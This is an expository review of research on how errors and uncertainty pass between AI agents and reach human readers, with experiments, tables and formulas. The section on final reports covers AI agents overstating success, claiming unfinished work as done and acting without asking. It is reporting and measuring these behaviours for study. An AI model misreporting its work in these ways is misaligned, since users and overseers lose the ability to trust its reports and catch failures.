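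The messages often helped when the receiver would otherwise have been wrong. But in 297 (11.1%) of the 2,667 cases that the receiver could answer correctly from its evidence alone, it gave a wrong answer after reading the message. The rate was 32% for the worst combination of model and task. These rates understate how often a wrong message leads to a wrong answer, because the message was right in many of the 2,667 cases.

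The receivers mostly copied the answers they were sent. Of the 82 changed answers that Gong and colleagues examined, 77 matched the specific wrong answer in the message. The researchers also reversed the conclusions of some messages while keeping the evidence citations and the format. In all 11 combinations of model and task, accuracy fell when a right conclusion became wrong and rose when a wrong one became right. These reversals also changed much of the surrounding text. When the researchers edited only the answer and one sentence stating it, the effect was statistically significant in four of nine combinations, so the reasoning in a message probably adds to its influence.

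An extra message can't hurt an ideal decision maker, which can always ignore it. These agents could not reliably ignore extra messages, even though they had enough evidence to answer correctly. The orchestrator in the supplier case is in a weaker position because it has no evidence of its own about the certificate.

Wrong messages still misled the receiver when it had answered before seeing them, and when it had been explicitly told to give priority to the evidence. Pointing out exactly where the message went wrong helped most, and a general warning helped less. But pointing out the exact location requires already knowing where the error is, so the receiver is hardly needed to find it.

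A system could instead withhold messages that seem unreliable. If that gains $G$ percentage points of accuracy when the message is wrong and costs $L$ points when it is right, it pays only if the share of withheld messages that are really wrong exceeds

$$\frac{L}{L + G}.$$

Gong and colleagues put this threshold at about 66% for the database queries and 94% for one set of multi-step questions. Withholding a correct message lowered accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 points, more than withholding a wrong one raised it. An orchestrator that discards reports on a vague suspicion would therefore probably lower its accuracy.

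### How wording affects acceptance

A stored note resembles a subagent's report, because the agent that reads it later usually can't question whoever wrote it. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested programs that store information from conversations for later use. Two commercial products, mem0 and LangMem, have a language model rewrite remarks as separate facts. Kwon gave them five casual remarks saying that a user called Alice had become an administrator, and both products turned all five into plain statements of fact. For example, mem0 stored a remark made during a chat about a broken coffee machine as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026."

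None of the remarks Kwon calls hedged contained a word like "probably", and one began "Just confirming". The products mainly removed the casual tone and the information that a user had merely said this. Kwon's measure counted a note as rewritten if it no longer attributed the claim to anyone, so a program that puts "user:" before every remark would almost never be counted as rewriting one. A smaller test of a third product, Zep, used real hedges. Across twelve names, Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it did so with "rumor has it" for 11 of them.

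The more informative experiment tested the agent that reads the note. Kwon placed different versions of the same false claim directly in the prompt of an agent that controlled access to files and other resources. Every version said that Alice was an administrator, when she was really a "viewer", the lowest of four levels. The agent could grant, deny or escalate each request. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model wrongly granted.

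| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Same claim, credited to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| Same claim, credited to the "system of record" | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Alice is reportedly an admin | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 68 |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
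| Rumor has it Alice is an admin | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that fully believed the note would score 81%, a figure that comes from the mix of requests. A claim from an unnamed user deserves less trust than an entry in an official system, but only Haiku treated the two very differently. Most hedges had a large effect, but "reportedly" had almost none, even though a writer who uses it is only repeating what someone else said.

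The models' written explanations suggest two reasons for this. In 18 of the 19 cases where Sonnet granted a request based on "reportedly", its explanation described the information as unverified. The explanations from GPT-4o mini and Llama never included the doubt and restated "reportedly an admin" as "an admin". These counts come from a keyword search, and a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision. Stronger models may make this mistake less often. GPT-5.4 wrongly granted only 5% of requests across three hearsay wordings, compared with 37% for Sonnet.

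A general tendency to grant requests doesn't explain the results. When Kwon reversed the set-up, so that Alice was an administrator and the note called her a viewer, the three models tested denied every legitimate request. In another task, agents decided whether to approve expenses using a budget figure that was too high. Again the stated source made no difference, but hedges worked less well. Sonnet wrongly approved 38% of expenses when the note gave the figure flatly and 33% when "probably around" preceded it. The agent may have taken the hedge to mean the figure was slightly off, which would not change most decisions.

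Gong and colleagues also found that receivers switched to wrong answers about equally often whether the message was attributed to a teammate, labeled "unverified tool output" or left unattributed. The evidence is stronger for one of their two question sets, because the other was too small to rule out an effect of the labels.

However, sources can matter when an orchestrator has several agents to choose from. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), orchestrators could consult four subagents, one of which gave risky advice. Swapping the model names displayed for the subagents, which made the labels false, raised the rate at which the orchestrators adopted the risky claim from 56.2% to 70.8%. Kwon's agents saw only one claim, so they could not use a source label to choose between competing claims.

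### Notes that were once true

A confident note can become wrong without anyone making a mistake. Kwon wrote conversations in which someone mentions Alice's promotion early on, unrelated talk follows, and Alice later goes back to being a viewer. In some versions a participant mentions the change, and in others it happens outside the conversation.

When the conversation included the correction, mem0 and LangMem both handled it properly, and the agent that read their notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrongly granted none of 16 requests. Without the correction, both products kept the promotion as a settled fact, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0's notes and 12 of 16 with LangMem's.

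A program cannot record a correction it never receives, so even a word-for-word note would have been just as out of date. But a note can include the date of its information so that a later agent knows when to check it. The supplier report did not include one. Kwon says the stored facts carry no trace of their age, but mem0's note did contain an approximate date. LangMem's note dated Alice's promotion to "last week", which becomes misleading as the note gets older. The date in mem0's notes seems to have helped little, since the agent wrongly granted nearly as many requests with them.

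### Tags, distrust and a second source

Kwon tried three ways of making agents more careful with a stored note. The mildest was a tag beside the claim marking it as unverified. Kwon tested the tag on wrong notes to see how many bad decisions it prevented, and on correct notes to see how often it made agents escalate unnecessarily.

| Model | Wrong note, no tag: requests wrongly granted | Wrong note, tag: requests wrongly granted | Correct note, tag: requests escalated |
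|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The tag made the two Claude models much safer, but they also escalated many requests that they could have decided themselves. It had little or no effect on the other three models' wrong decisions, even though the wording "recorded but never verified" had stopped those decisions completely. Kwon's explanation is that a model can ignore a tag, which leaves the confident sentence intact, whereas a tentative sentence puts the doubt into the claim itself. This is plausible, but the two versions differed in more than where they placed the doubt.

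A tag that appears on every note can't help an agent tell good notes from bad ones. To do that, it would have to appear only on doubtful notes, which requires the writer to record the doubt, for instance in a labelled field.

The next option was to tell the agent that the note was unreliable and not to trust it. This reduced wrong grants to zero in all five models, but the models also escalated every request when the note was correct. They were following the instruction, which told them to escalate if a decision depended on the note, and every decision did.

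Escalating everything is sometimes the right policy, just as the orchestrator in the earlier example did best by checking every unlabelled answer. Kwon's test of unnecessary escalation used only correct notes, which makes constant escalation look as wasteful as possible. In a system whose notes are nearly always right, though, the policy would send a person many requests that the agent could have handled.

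Only the third option let agents tell the difference. Kwon gave three of the models a directory with Alice's current clearance. When the directory contradicted the note, they followed the directory, and when the two agreed, they granted the legitimate requests. They made no wrong grants and escalated nothing. Agents used the directory correctly even when the note was a flat assertion with no warning, so the improvement came from the directory.

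This was an easy test. The directory was always right and the prompt described it as authoritative, so an agent could succeed by ignoring the note. Kwon did not test what agents do when the second source is also out of date, or when nothing indicates which source is better. Gong and colleagues' receivers also had good evidence, but often followed the wrong message. They had to work out the answer from passages or a database's structure, which probably made the conflict harder to notice than a directory entry of "viewer". In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, where conditions were also less tidy, an independent check had a weaker effect, reducing the adoption of unsafe claims from 63.8% to 34.9%.

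Changing how the note is written also helps. Kwon told the model that extracts facts to keep any hedge or attribution from the original remark. With hearsay, this reduced wrong grants from 45% to 10% and raised escalations from 35% to 70%. Firm statements from a good source stayed firm, and the agent acted on them without escalating. But preserving uncertainty only helps if the receiving agent can use it. When agents read the casual remarks about Alice word for word, Sonnet made no wrong grants, while the other four models made as many as they did with the rewritten notes.

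These scenarios are all invented, and Kwon ran the models at temperature zero, the least random setting, so each percentage applies to a fixed set of requests and isn't a failure rate for working systems. When the wording test was repeated with three models at a more typical temperature, the pattern was much the same. The differences between wordings are more likely than the exact percentages to hold in working systems, but those differences also varied between the two tasks.

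### Reports that can contradict one another

An orchestrator without an authoritative directory may still be able to compare reports. Anthropic tested this in August 2026 with a "listener" agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four "scouts". The scouts described overlapping parts of the situation, and one gave false information at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that any scout might be unreliable, but it could find out by noticing which one kept contradicting the others.

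Newer models did this better. As the bad scout gave false reports more often, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Anthropic compared the listeners with a policy of trusting every report and a policy of excluding the bad scout as soon as two others had contradicted it.

Unlike the listener, an orchestrator may never see a true report that contradicts a false one. It tends to give each subagent a different part of the task, since having two do the same work seems wasteful. It also usually can't learn over time which subagents to trust, because most of them end after a single report.

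Asking more agents can also strengthen a bad claim. When the orchestrators in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* had to consult all four subagents, evidence countered the risky advice in 35.2% of tasks, up from 16.2% when they chose whom to consult. Evidence supporting the advice also rose, from 39.0% to 64.5%. The orchestrator therefore has to judge whether agreement between agents is real support or a shared mistake.

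Checking is easier when agents can test a claim directly. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter decided which were valid and new. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents without the forum found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's flaws were in parts of the projects that the independent agents were not told to search. In the parts that both searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Anthropic does not say how many findings the reviewers or the arbiter rejected, so the experiment shows that a team can work productively with such checks but not how much the checks contributed.

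Too little trust also does damage. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents discussed two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then voted for one. The facts that all four knew pointed to the worse option, but each agent also had private facts, and combining these across the group showed that the other option was better. Groups of Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 attempts, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. Choosing at random would have given 50%, so discussing the shared facts was leading most groups to the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

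Those votes could have resulted from an agent not mentioning its private fact, or from the others hearing it and staying with the majority. The scores don't distinguish between these two failures. An orchestrator can make the second mistake if three subagents recommend a supplier and it dismisses a fourth that reports an expired certificate. Anthropic points out that a general instruction to be more sceptical would help the listener with the unreliable scout but make this problem worse. It found that every model it tested understood in the abstract that agreement is not necessarily evidence, but they did not act on this without prompting.

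## What the human reader learns

The orchestrator's final answer is one more hand-off. The purchasing manager in the supplier case normally sees only that answer, so the manager depends on the orchestrator much as the orchestrator depended on the subagent. Unlike the agents, the manager can phone the supplier, but will know to do so only if the answer shows that a call is needed.

The manager read that the supplier meets the safety standard. A more useful answer would have been: "I could not confirm that this supplier is certified. Its certificate has expired, and the public registry did not load. I suggest asking for a current certificate before you order." In about thirty words, this covers the evidence, the failed check and a way to settle the question. "The supplier is probably certified" would be shorter, but the manager wouldn't know what was doubtful or how to resolve it.

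A final answer also mixes well-supported claims with poorly supported ones. The reader might learn that the supplier meets the safety standard, charges the least and delivers within six weeks. The price may come from a written quotation and the safety claim from an expired certificate, but the reader sees both stated with the same confidence.

### What readers notice in a relayed text

Ghafouri and Ferrara tested how people respond to text that has passed through many agents. For each of five kinds of text, they recruited about 200 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Some read the original, and the others read a version that had gone through 100 relays and a final rewrite for a human reader.

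People who read the original library story answered 81% of four factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who read the relayed version, mostly because the relayed text had lost some of the facts. Most readers of the relayed story knew the project's cost (78%) and how many residents supported it (88%), but almost none knew how many jobs it would create (2%) or which councilman had opposed it (1%). They also rated the story as less informative, at 2.86 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.49 for the original, so they sensed that something was missing but couldn't tell what. Their support for the project did not differ significantly from that of people who read the original.

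In the experiment on certainty, each participant read a hedged text and an assertive text about artificial sweeteners. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Hedged, original | Hedged, relayed | Assertive, original | Assertive, relayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Trustworthy | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
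| Appropriately confident | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Readers found both texts more credible after relaying, and almost equally credible, although one began as speculation and the other as settled fact. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that both texts came to sound more confident, but in their own measurements assertive texts became less assertive over the chain. A simpler explanation is that readers preferred the moderate versions to the originals, which the researchers had deliberately exaggerated. The higher ratings may even have been deserved, since the experiment did not compare the ratings with the real evidence on sweeteners. Readers did not become more willing to use sweeteners.

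Readers were better at noticing a loss of balance. One text set out three views on data privacy, and an average of 0.91 views remained after the relays. Readers' agreement that the text presented several perspectives fairly fell from 5.90 to 4.85. Ratings of fairness to both sides fell from 6.46 to 4.46 for a text about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Readers' support for hosting the speaker hardly changed, but they became less confident in their position.

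The final rewrite for a human reader restored almost none of the library story's lost details, but it changed emotional content. Among social media posts in which someone worried about a new job, 96% still read as anxious after 100 relays. After the rewrite, only 27% did, and 55% read as hopeful. If orchestrators do the same with work reports, a subagent's worried report could sound optimistic by the time it reaches the manager. But these were personal posts, and a language model classified the emotions.

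The experiments tested texts only after a hundred relays, so they can't show how much a reader loses after one or two. They suggest that readers detect some losses from the text alone, when it seems thin or one-sided. "The supplier meets the safety standard" gives no such clue, because it fully answers the manager's question.

### How often final reports overstate the work

The best evidence on real final reports comes from programming. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from conversations between developers and their agents. They compared each claim with the record of what the agent had done and found that 162 (37%) of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 100 of those contained more than one.

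Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that an agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success, though many of these reports described real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong place, so the request the user wanted to update had not changed.

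In one case, a program was playing no sound, and a subagent suggested that one component might not be receiving audio from the others. The final report stated that the component produces a stream that "doesn't carry audio data" and gave this as the cause of the silence, although no test had isolated that component. A developer who believed the report could have spent hours replacing a part that worked.

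Reports of success are also common when the work has failed. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test in which agents build on their own code over many steps, examined 2,157 final reports. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported completion and named no shortcoming. It did the same in 73% of successful steps. If a share $\pi$ of all steps succeed, the chance that a step with such a clean report really succeeded is

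$$\frac{0.73\,\pi}{0.73\,\pi + 0.52\,(1-\pi)}.$$

With $\pi = 0.5$ this is 58%, so a clean report raises the reader's estimate by only eight percentage points. In another 26% of failed steps, the agent did name specific failures, usually with plenty of time left to work on them.

When agents misreport their results, they seem mainly to overstate success. *MCAIR* (2026) screened successful runs for a different experiment and found no agent that completed its task and then reported failure. A reader therefore can't expect overstated and understated reports to cancel out.

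Agents' progress reports can be less accurate during a task than at the end. In the most extreme case in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), a system reported its progress correctly 97.4% of the time after finishing the work, but only 8.2% of the time at earlier checkpoints. Asking an agent to check its work again doesn't always help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to verify a feature again, item by item. The agent reported that all ten tasks were complete, but when the developer tried the feature, it immediately produced an error because the database lacked a column.

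Model developers publish some figures of their own in system cards, which give a model's test results at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes a measure of lying about completed work. An automatic classifier scanned training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. It flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the comparison.

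The rates of 0.18% and 37% differ mostly because the studies defined errors differently. Anthropic built its classifier to flag only clear-cut contradictions, whereas Yang and colleagues counted any claim that went beyond the evidence. The classifier would probably not flag "The supplier is certified", because the subagent did find a certificate, but the claim would fail the stricter test because the certificate had expired. The tasks and models also differed.

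Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated sessions in which another model probed Mythos 5.1's behaviour and a judge model scored it. Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have finished work less often than earlier models. It scored about the same as other recent models on leaving out important facts and on failing to disclose its own poor work. An omission misled the manager, so fewer false claims of completion may do little to prevent cases like that one. The card lists work with several agents among the audit's blind spots, because the probing model has to play the other agents itself.

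Older models did much worse on at least one such test. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a blog post by the company Digital Applied about an earlier Anthropic system card, reports that Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of code in 4.6% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 65.2%. Such rates depend heavily on the test, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting how often an ordinary summary will mislead someone.

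### Failures that users notice and post about

Users' accounts show which failures reach people, though they are a poor guide to how common each one is. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model found 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a task in a way its user had not expected. These posts contained 6,623 failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories.

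Agents misreported what they had done in 10.3% of the failures. One user learned that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise. In another 3.6%, agents expressed more certainty than they had grounds for. Agents also misdescribed their own tools (3.1%). One told its user that it couldn't send email, although it was connected to Gmail.

Two categories come close to covering unstated assumptions, though none covers them directly. In 11.5% of the failures, the agent departed from an agreed or expected way of working, often without mentioning it. In 4.2%, it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. These figures probably leave out most unstated assumptions, because users have no reason to complain about an assumption that turns out to be right or that nobody discovers.

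These percentages are shares of the complaints, not of all tasks. A failure appears in the data only if it happens, the user notices it, and the user decides to write about it. If these have the probabilities $f_k$, $n_k$ and $q_k$ for failure type $k$, its expected share of the complaints is

$$s_k = \frac{f_k\, n_k\, q_k}{\sum_j f_j\, n_j\, q_j}.$$

Reddit posts most understate the failures that users are least likely to notice. If two failures are equally common and equally likely to prompt a post once noticed, but users notice one 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time, Reddit will contain nine complaints about the first for every one about the second. The experts who labelled traces for MAST could at least find some failures that no user had seen. People also tend to post about unusual or infuriating experiences, and the collection leaned towards communities that discuss programming.

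To get better estimates, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users of agents. When asked to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one. Each participant then read short scenarios for five of the categories and reported whether the same thing had happened to them. Overconfidence was among the most familiar failures; 13 of 17 people had experienced it. The categories' ranking by experience had almost no correlation (0.03) with their ranking by number of Reddit complaints.

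The survey removes the bias that comes from people choosing to post, but participants still couldn't report failures they had never noticed. They tended to rate more serious failures as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). False accounts of work and steps taken without asking were among the failures they rated as serious and hard to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the figures for individual categories are rough.

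Users who had been misled often began checking the work themselves. One participant, whose agent had changed more than the task called for, also made a habit of looking at the changed files "rather than trusting the agent's summary". That works for someone who can read code and has the time. Mittal and colleagues note that full traces are hard to inspect because they list events in order and leave the user to work out which ones matter.

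Another model can do some of this reading. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and traces and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It caught 60% of them. When they instead had it extract each claim and compare it with the record, guided by their list of common problems, it caught 87% and raised fewer false alarms.

### How stated confidence changes reliance

Even when the orchestrator passes on a doubt, the reader may not use it well. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people more likely to check an answer. In one, doubt expressed in the first person made people rely less on wrong answers. But *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites an experiment in which hedging lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, without improving their accuracy.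 When people trust all answers less, they reject good ones along with bad ones.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people, in which participants felt surer of their own decisions when the AI was more certain. The difference was only 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, but whether the AI's advice was correct affected their confidence even less.

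In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered questions together with AI partners. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict when people changed their answers, and the quality of its explanation mattered more. Earlier work cited in the paper found that explanations help most when they show where and why the AI might fail. These findings support telling the manager about the expired certificate and the failed registry page instead of just adding "probably".

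Giving readers sources to check may help them find wrong answers. But citations can also raise trust when the cited material gives little support, according to research summarised in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026). For example, a link to the supplier's certificate might reassure a manager who never opens it to check the date.

More detail about uncertainty can backfire too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment, tested displays that marked uncertainty in individual words, in the relations between items in an answer, or in the answer as a whole. Marking words made people agree with the AI more often but didn't help them detect its errors. Marking relations made them click fewer links and search the web less. They seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

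### When there are too many caveats

Given these results, passing every doubt on to the reader is a risky solution. If forty subagents each reported two caveats, the manager would receive eighty. Most would be trivial, such as a delivery estimate that might be off by a day, and the manager could easily miss the expired certificate among them. None of the experiments above tested a report like this, so the size of the risk is unknown.

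A report with no caveats is hardly better. If forty subagents each return one claim that is 95% likely to be right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all forty are right is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%. A report that states all forty claims without caveats would then have about an 87% chance of containing a mistake, although perhaps not one that affects the decision.

A rough model shows what selection can gain. Suppose that one caveat matters, that the orchestrator shows the reader $m$ caveats, and that the reader follows up $k$ of them at random. If the important caveat is among those shown with probability $c(m)$, the chance that the reader follows it up is

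$$c(m)\cdot\min\left(1, \frac{k}{m}\right).$$

A manager who has time to follow up on five of eighty items, and picks them at random, has a 6% chance of reaching the important one. If the orchestrator shows only ten items and includes the important one 90% of the time, the chance is 45%. If it shows five and includes the important one 70% of the time, the chance is 70%. Real managers don't pick at random, and might well recognise an expired safety certificate as urgent, but a moderately good selection can still be much more useful than a complete list.

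The orchestrator may choose badly. In the last case, the important caveat is missing 30% of the time, and the manager can't tell unless the full list is easy to open. The orchestrator also can't select a caveat it never received. If the subagent reports only "The supplier is certified", $c(m)$ is zero however many caveats the answer contains.

If a dozen subagents could not reach the same website, one sentence can cover all of them with very little loss. The caveats that most need to stay are those that could change the decision, particularly when the reader can resolve them. The expired certificate is one of these, because the recommendation depends on it and one phone call might resolve it. It belongs beside the recommendation, where the manager will see it before placing an order.

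## How to compute uncertainty across several agents

Suppose an answer depends on three steps, each right 90% of the time, and an error in any of them makes the answer wrong. If the errors are independent, the answer is right only $0.9^3 = 72.9\%$ of the time. An orchestrator that reports the last step's 90% as its confidence in the answer understates the error rate, which is about 27% rather than 10%.

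Agreement between agents can justify more confidence than any one agent deserves. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If their errors are independent and all five say yes, the odds that they are right are

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^5 \approx 69 \text{ to } 1,$$

which is a probability of about 98.6%. If four of them copied the first, the orchestrator has only one opinion, and it justifies 70%.

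An orchestrator may not know whether the agents copied. Even a 10% chance that they did matters a lot, because copying guarantees unanimity, whereas five independent agents would all agree only 17% of the time. Unanimity is therefore itself a sign of copying. The probability that "yes" is right becomes

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.7^5 + 0.1 \times 0.7}{0.9 \times (0.7^5 + 0.3^5) + 0.1} \approx 87\%,$$

so the risk of error is about nine times what it would be if the agents were certainly independent.

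The calculation for the three steps also assumes that their errors are independent. If the steps all fail on the same tasks, the answer is right 90% of the time, and if no two ever fail on the same task, it is right 70% of the time. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a run can be poorly calibrated even if every step is well calibrated. The paper also proves a limit on how wrong the simple multiplication can be, which depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. It found that errors at different steps were linked in real agents' traces.

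### Combining one agent's successive steps

Early methods dealt with a single agent that works in steps. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, studied an agent that repeatedly wrote down a thought, took an action such as a Wikipedia search, and read the result. SAUP computes an uncertainty $U_i$ for each step from the token probabilities, multiplies it by a weight $W_i$, and combines the $N$ steps:

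$$U = \left(\frac{W_1^2U_1^2 + W_2^2U_2^2 + \cdots + W_N^2U_N^2}{N}\right)^{1/2}.$$

A step gets more weight if the agent seems to have gone off track. A language model measures how far the agent's work has drifted from the question and how poorly the search result fits the action. A statistical model trained on hand-labelled runs then uses these two measurements to estimate whether the agent is on track, somewhat off track or far off track.

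On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, this gave an AUROC of 0.787 with the small Llama 3 model, compared with 0.599 for semantic entropy. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, it scored 0.778, barely above the 0.772 of the best single-step measure. A version without the hand labels, which used the plain distances as weights, still reached 0.755 on StrategyQA with the small Llama model. With the larger Llama model, it scored 0.809, compared with 0.783 for the trained version.

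SAUP's score is a kind of average, so it doesn't grow with the number of steps. If every step has weight 1 and uncertainty 0.1, a three-step run and a thirty-step run both score 0.1. But if each step had an independent 10% chance of ruining the answer, 27% of the three-step runs and 96% of the thirty-step runs would fail. The score can help rank runs from most to least doubtful, but it isn't the probability that a run has failed.

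Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, separate a step's own uncertainty from what it inherits. Suppose an agent picks one of two web pages at random, and one page always leads it to answer "certified" and the other "not certified". Once it has read a page, it has no doubt about the answer, so the last step's own entropy is 0. But before the run began, either answer was equally likely, so the total entropy is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and the last step inherited all of it from the choice of page. For the decision $y_t$ at step $t$, given the task $x$ and the earlier decisions $y_{<t}$,

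$$H(y_t \mid x) = H(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + I(y_t; y_{<t} \mid x).$$

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the step's own uncertainty, and the last is the mutual information, which measures how much the earlier decisions determine this one.

An exact calculation would have to follow every path the agent could take. With five options at each of ten steps, there are nearly ten million paths. UProp instead samples several decisions at each step and continues from one of them, so a ten-step run with five samples per step needs only 50 samples. It estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the chosen decision differs in meaning from the alternatives, then averages the results over several runs.

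This shortcut assumes that similar decisions lead to similar next steps, which is often reasonable but not always true. For example, two nearly identical searches might return an expired certificate and a current one. In tests with models such as GPT-4.1 Nano and DeepSeek-V3, UProp improved AUROC by 2.3% to 11% over methods that measure each step separately and then combine the results. Like SAUP, UProp was tested on single agents, which searched Wikipedia or operated a computer.

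### Risk that passes between separate agents

Liu and colleagues' formula for an orchestrator that accepts a wrong report also works for several agents. With $u_v$ for agent $v$'s own error rate and $\alpha_{pv}$ for its chance of accepting a wrong message from sender $p$, the agent's total risk is

$$r_v = 1 - (1 - u_v)\prod_{p}\,(1 - \alpha_{pv}\, r_p),$$

where $r_p$ is the sender's own total risk and the product covers every agent whose message $v$ read. With three agents in a row, a 10% error rate for each and no rejected messages, this gives the 27.1% risk from the opening example.

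In one of their cases, three agents worked out how many hours each of four painters had worked. The right answer was 189. Two agents wrongly divided this by four and got 47.25, with uncertainties of 0.20 and 0.30. The other got 189, with an uncertainty of 0.05. A summariser relied heavily on the two wrong agents ($\alpha = 0.9$ for each) and little on the right one ($\alpha = 0.3$), and answered 47.25. Its own uncertainty was only 0.10, but the formula gave

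$$1 - 0.90 \times 0.82 \times 0.73 \times 0.985 \approx 0.469.$$

However, the formula overstates the risk when agents agree on the same answer. If five independent agents each have a 30% risk of error and an orchestrator accepts their unanimous "yes", the formula gives a risk of $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%, whereas the true risk in the opening example was 1.4%. The formula treats each message as a separate part that has to be right, like the supplier's price, delivery date and certificate. That suits an orchestrator that divides up a task, but not one that asks several agents the same question. For the same question, the formula may still rank answers usefully, but its output is not a sensible probability.

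To estimate $\alpha$, Liu and colleagues asked each agent, after it answered, to rate how much it had relied on each message. The ratings were informative, since when the sender was wrong, the receiver repeated the error in 5% of the cases with the lowest ratings and 97% of those with the highest. But setting every $\alpha$ to 1 lowered AUROC by at most 0.015 in eight of nine comparisons, so most of the benefit came from passing on the senders' uncertainty rather than from estimating $\alpha$.

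Liu and colleagues tested the method on teams of four separate agents. On medical questions, with the agents working in sequence, it raised AUROC from 0.754 to 0.842 when the inputs came from token probabilities, and from 0.600 to 0.791 when the agents stated their own confidence. It added about 0.2 seconds per question. UProp, which they had to adapt, scored 0.650 and took 11 seconds, and a method that reran the whole team several times scored 0.718 and took 41 seconds. They wrote their own versions of both methods because no official code was available.

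In this formula, a riskier sender can never make the receiver's answer safer. Yet an agent that rejects a message is more likely to be right if the message was wrong. A method from October 2026 allows for this. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate two effects for each message: $\delta^{(0)}$, how much the exchange changes the receiver's risk if the sender is right, and $\delta^{(1)}$, how much it does so if the sender is wrong. They weight the two by the sender's estimated risk $\hat r_p$:

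$$\hat r_v = \sigma\Bigl(b_v + \sum_p \bigl[(1-\hat r_p)\,\delta^{(0)}_{pv} + \hat r_p\,\delta^{(1)}_{pv}\bigr]\Bigr).$$

Here $b_v$ reflects the receiver's own uncertainty, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. As an illustration with invented numbers, take a receiver whose own risk is 20%. If it adopts the message, let the effects be −1 and +2, and if it rejects the message, +2 and −1. Its estimated risk is then:

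| What the receiver does | Sender has a 10% risk | Sender has a 60% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adopts the message | 11% | 36% |
| Rejects the message | 58% | 23% |

A small neural network learns the effects from past runs in which each agent's answer is marked right or wrong. It takes both agents' messages as input, so it can estimate the risk only after the receiver has answered. An orchestrator could use this estimate to hold back its own answer or rerun a step, but not to decide in advance whether to rely on a report.

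Ganguly and colleagues also used teams of four agents, built on very small Qwen3 models. Including the exchange between agents raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average over a version that used only the receiver's text. Passing risk along the whole sequence, instead of using only the previous agent's own uncertainty, added 0.024. Liu and colleagues' simpler formula outperformed this method on some tests with the largest of the three models, and every method was close to guessing on medical questions with the smallest.

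Both studies included a design in which specialists reported to a summariser, much as subagents report to an orchestrator. But the specialists all answered the same question, and neither study tested the more usual arrangement, in which each subagent does a different part of the task.

### How communication makes agreement misleading

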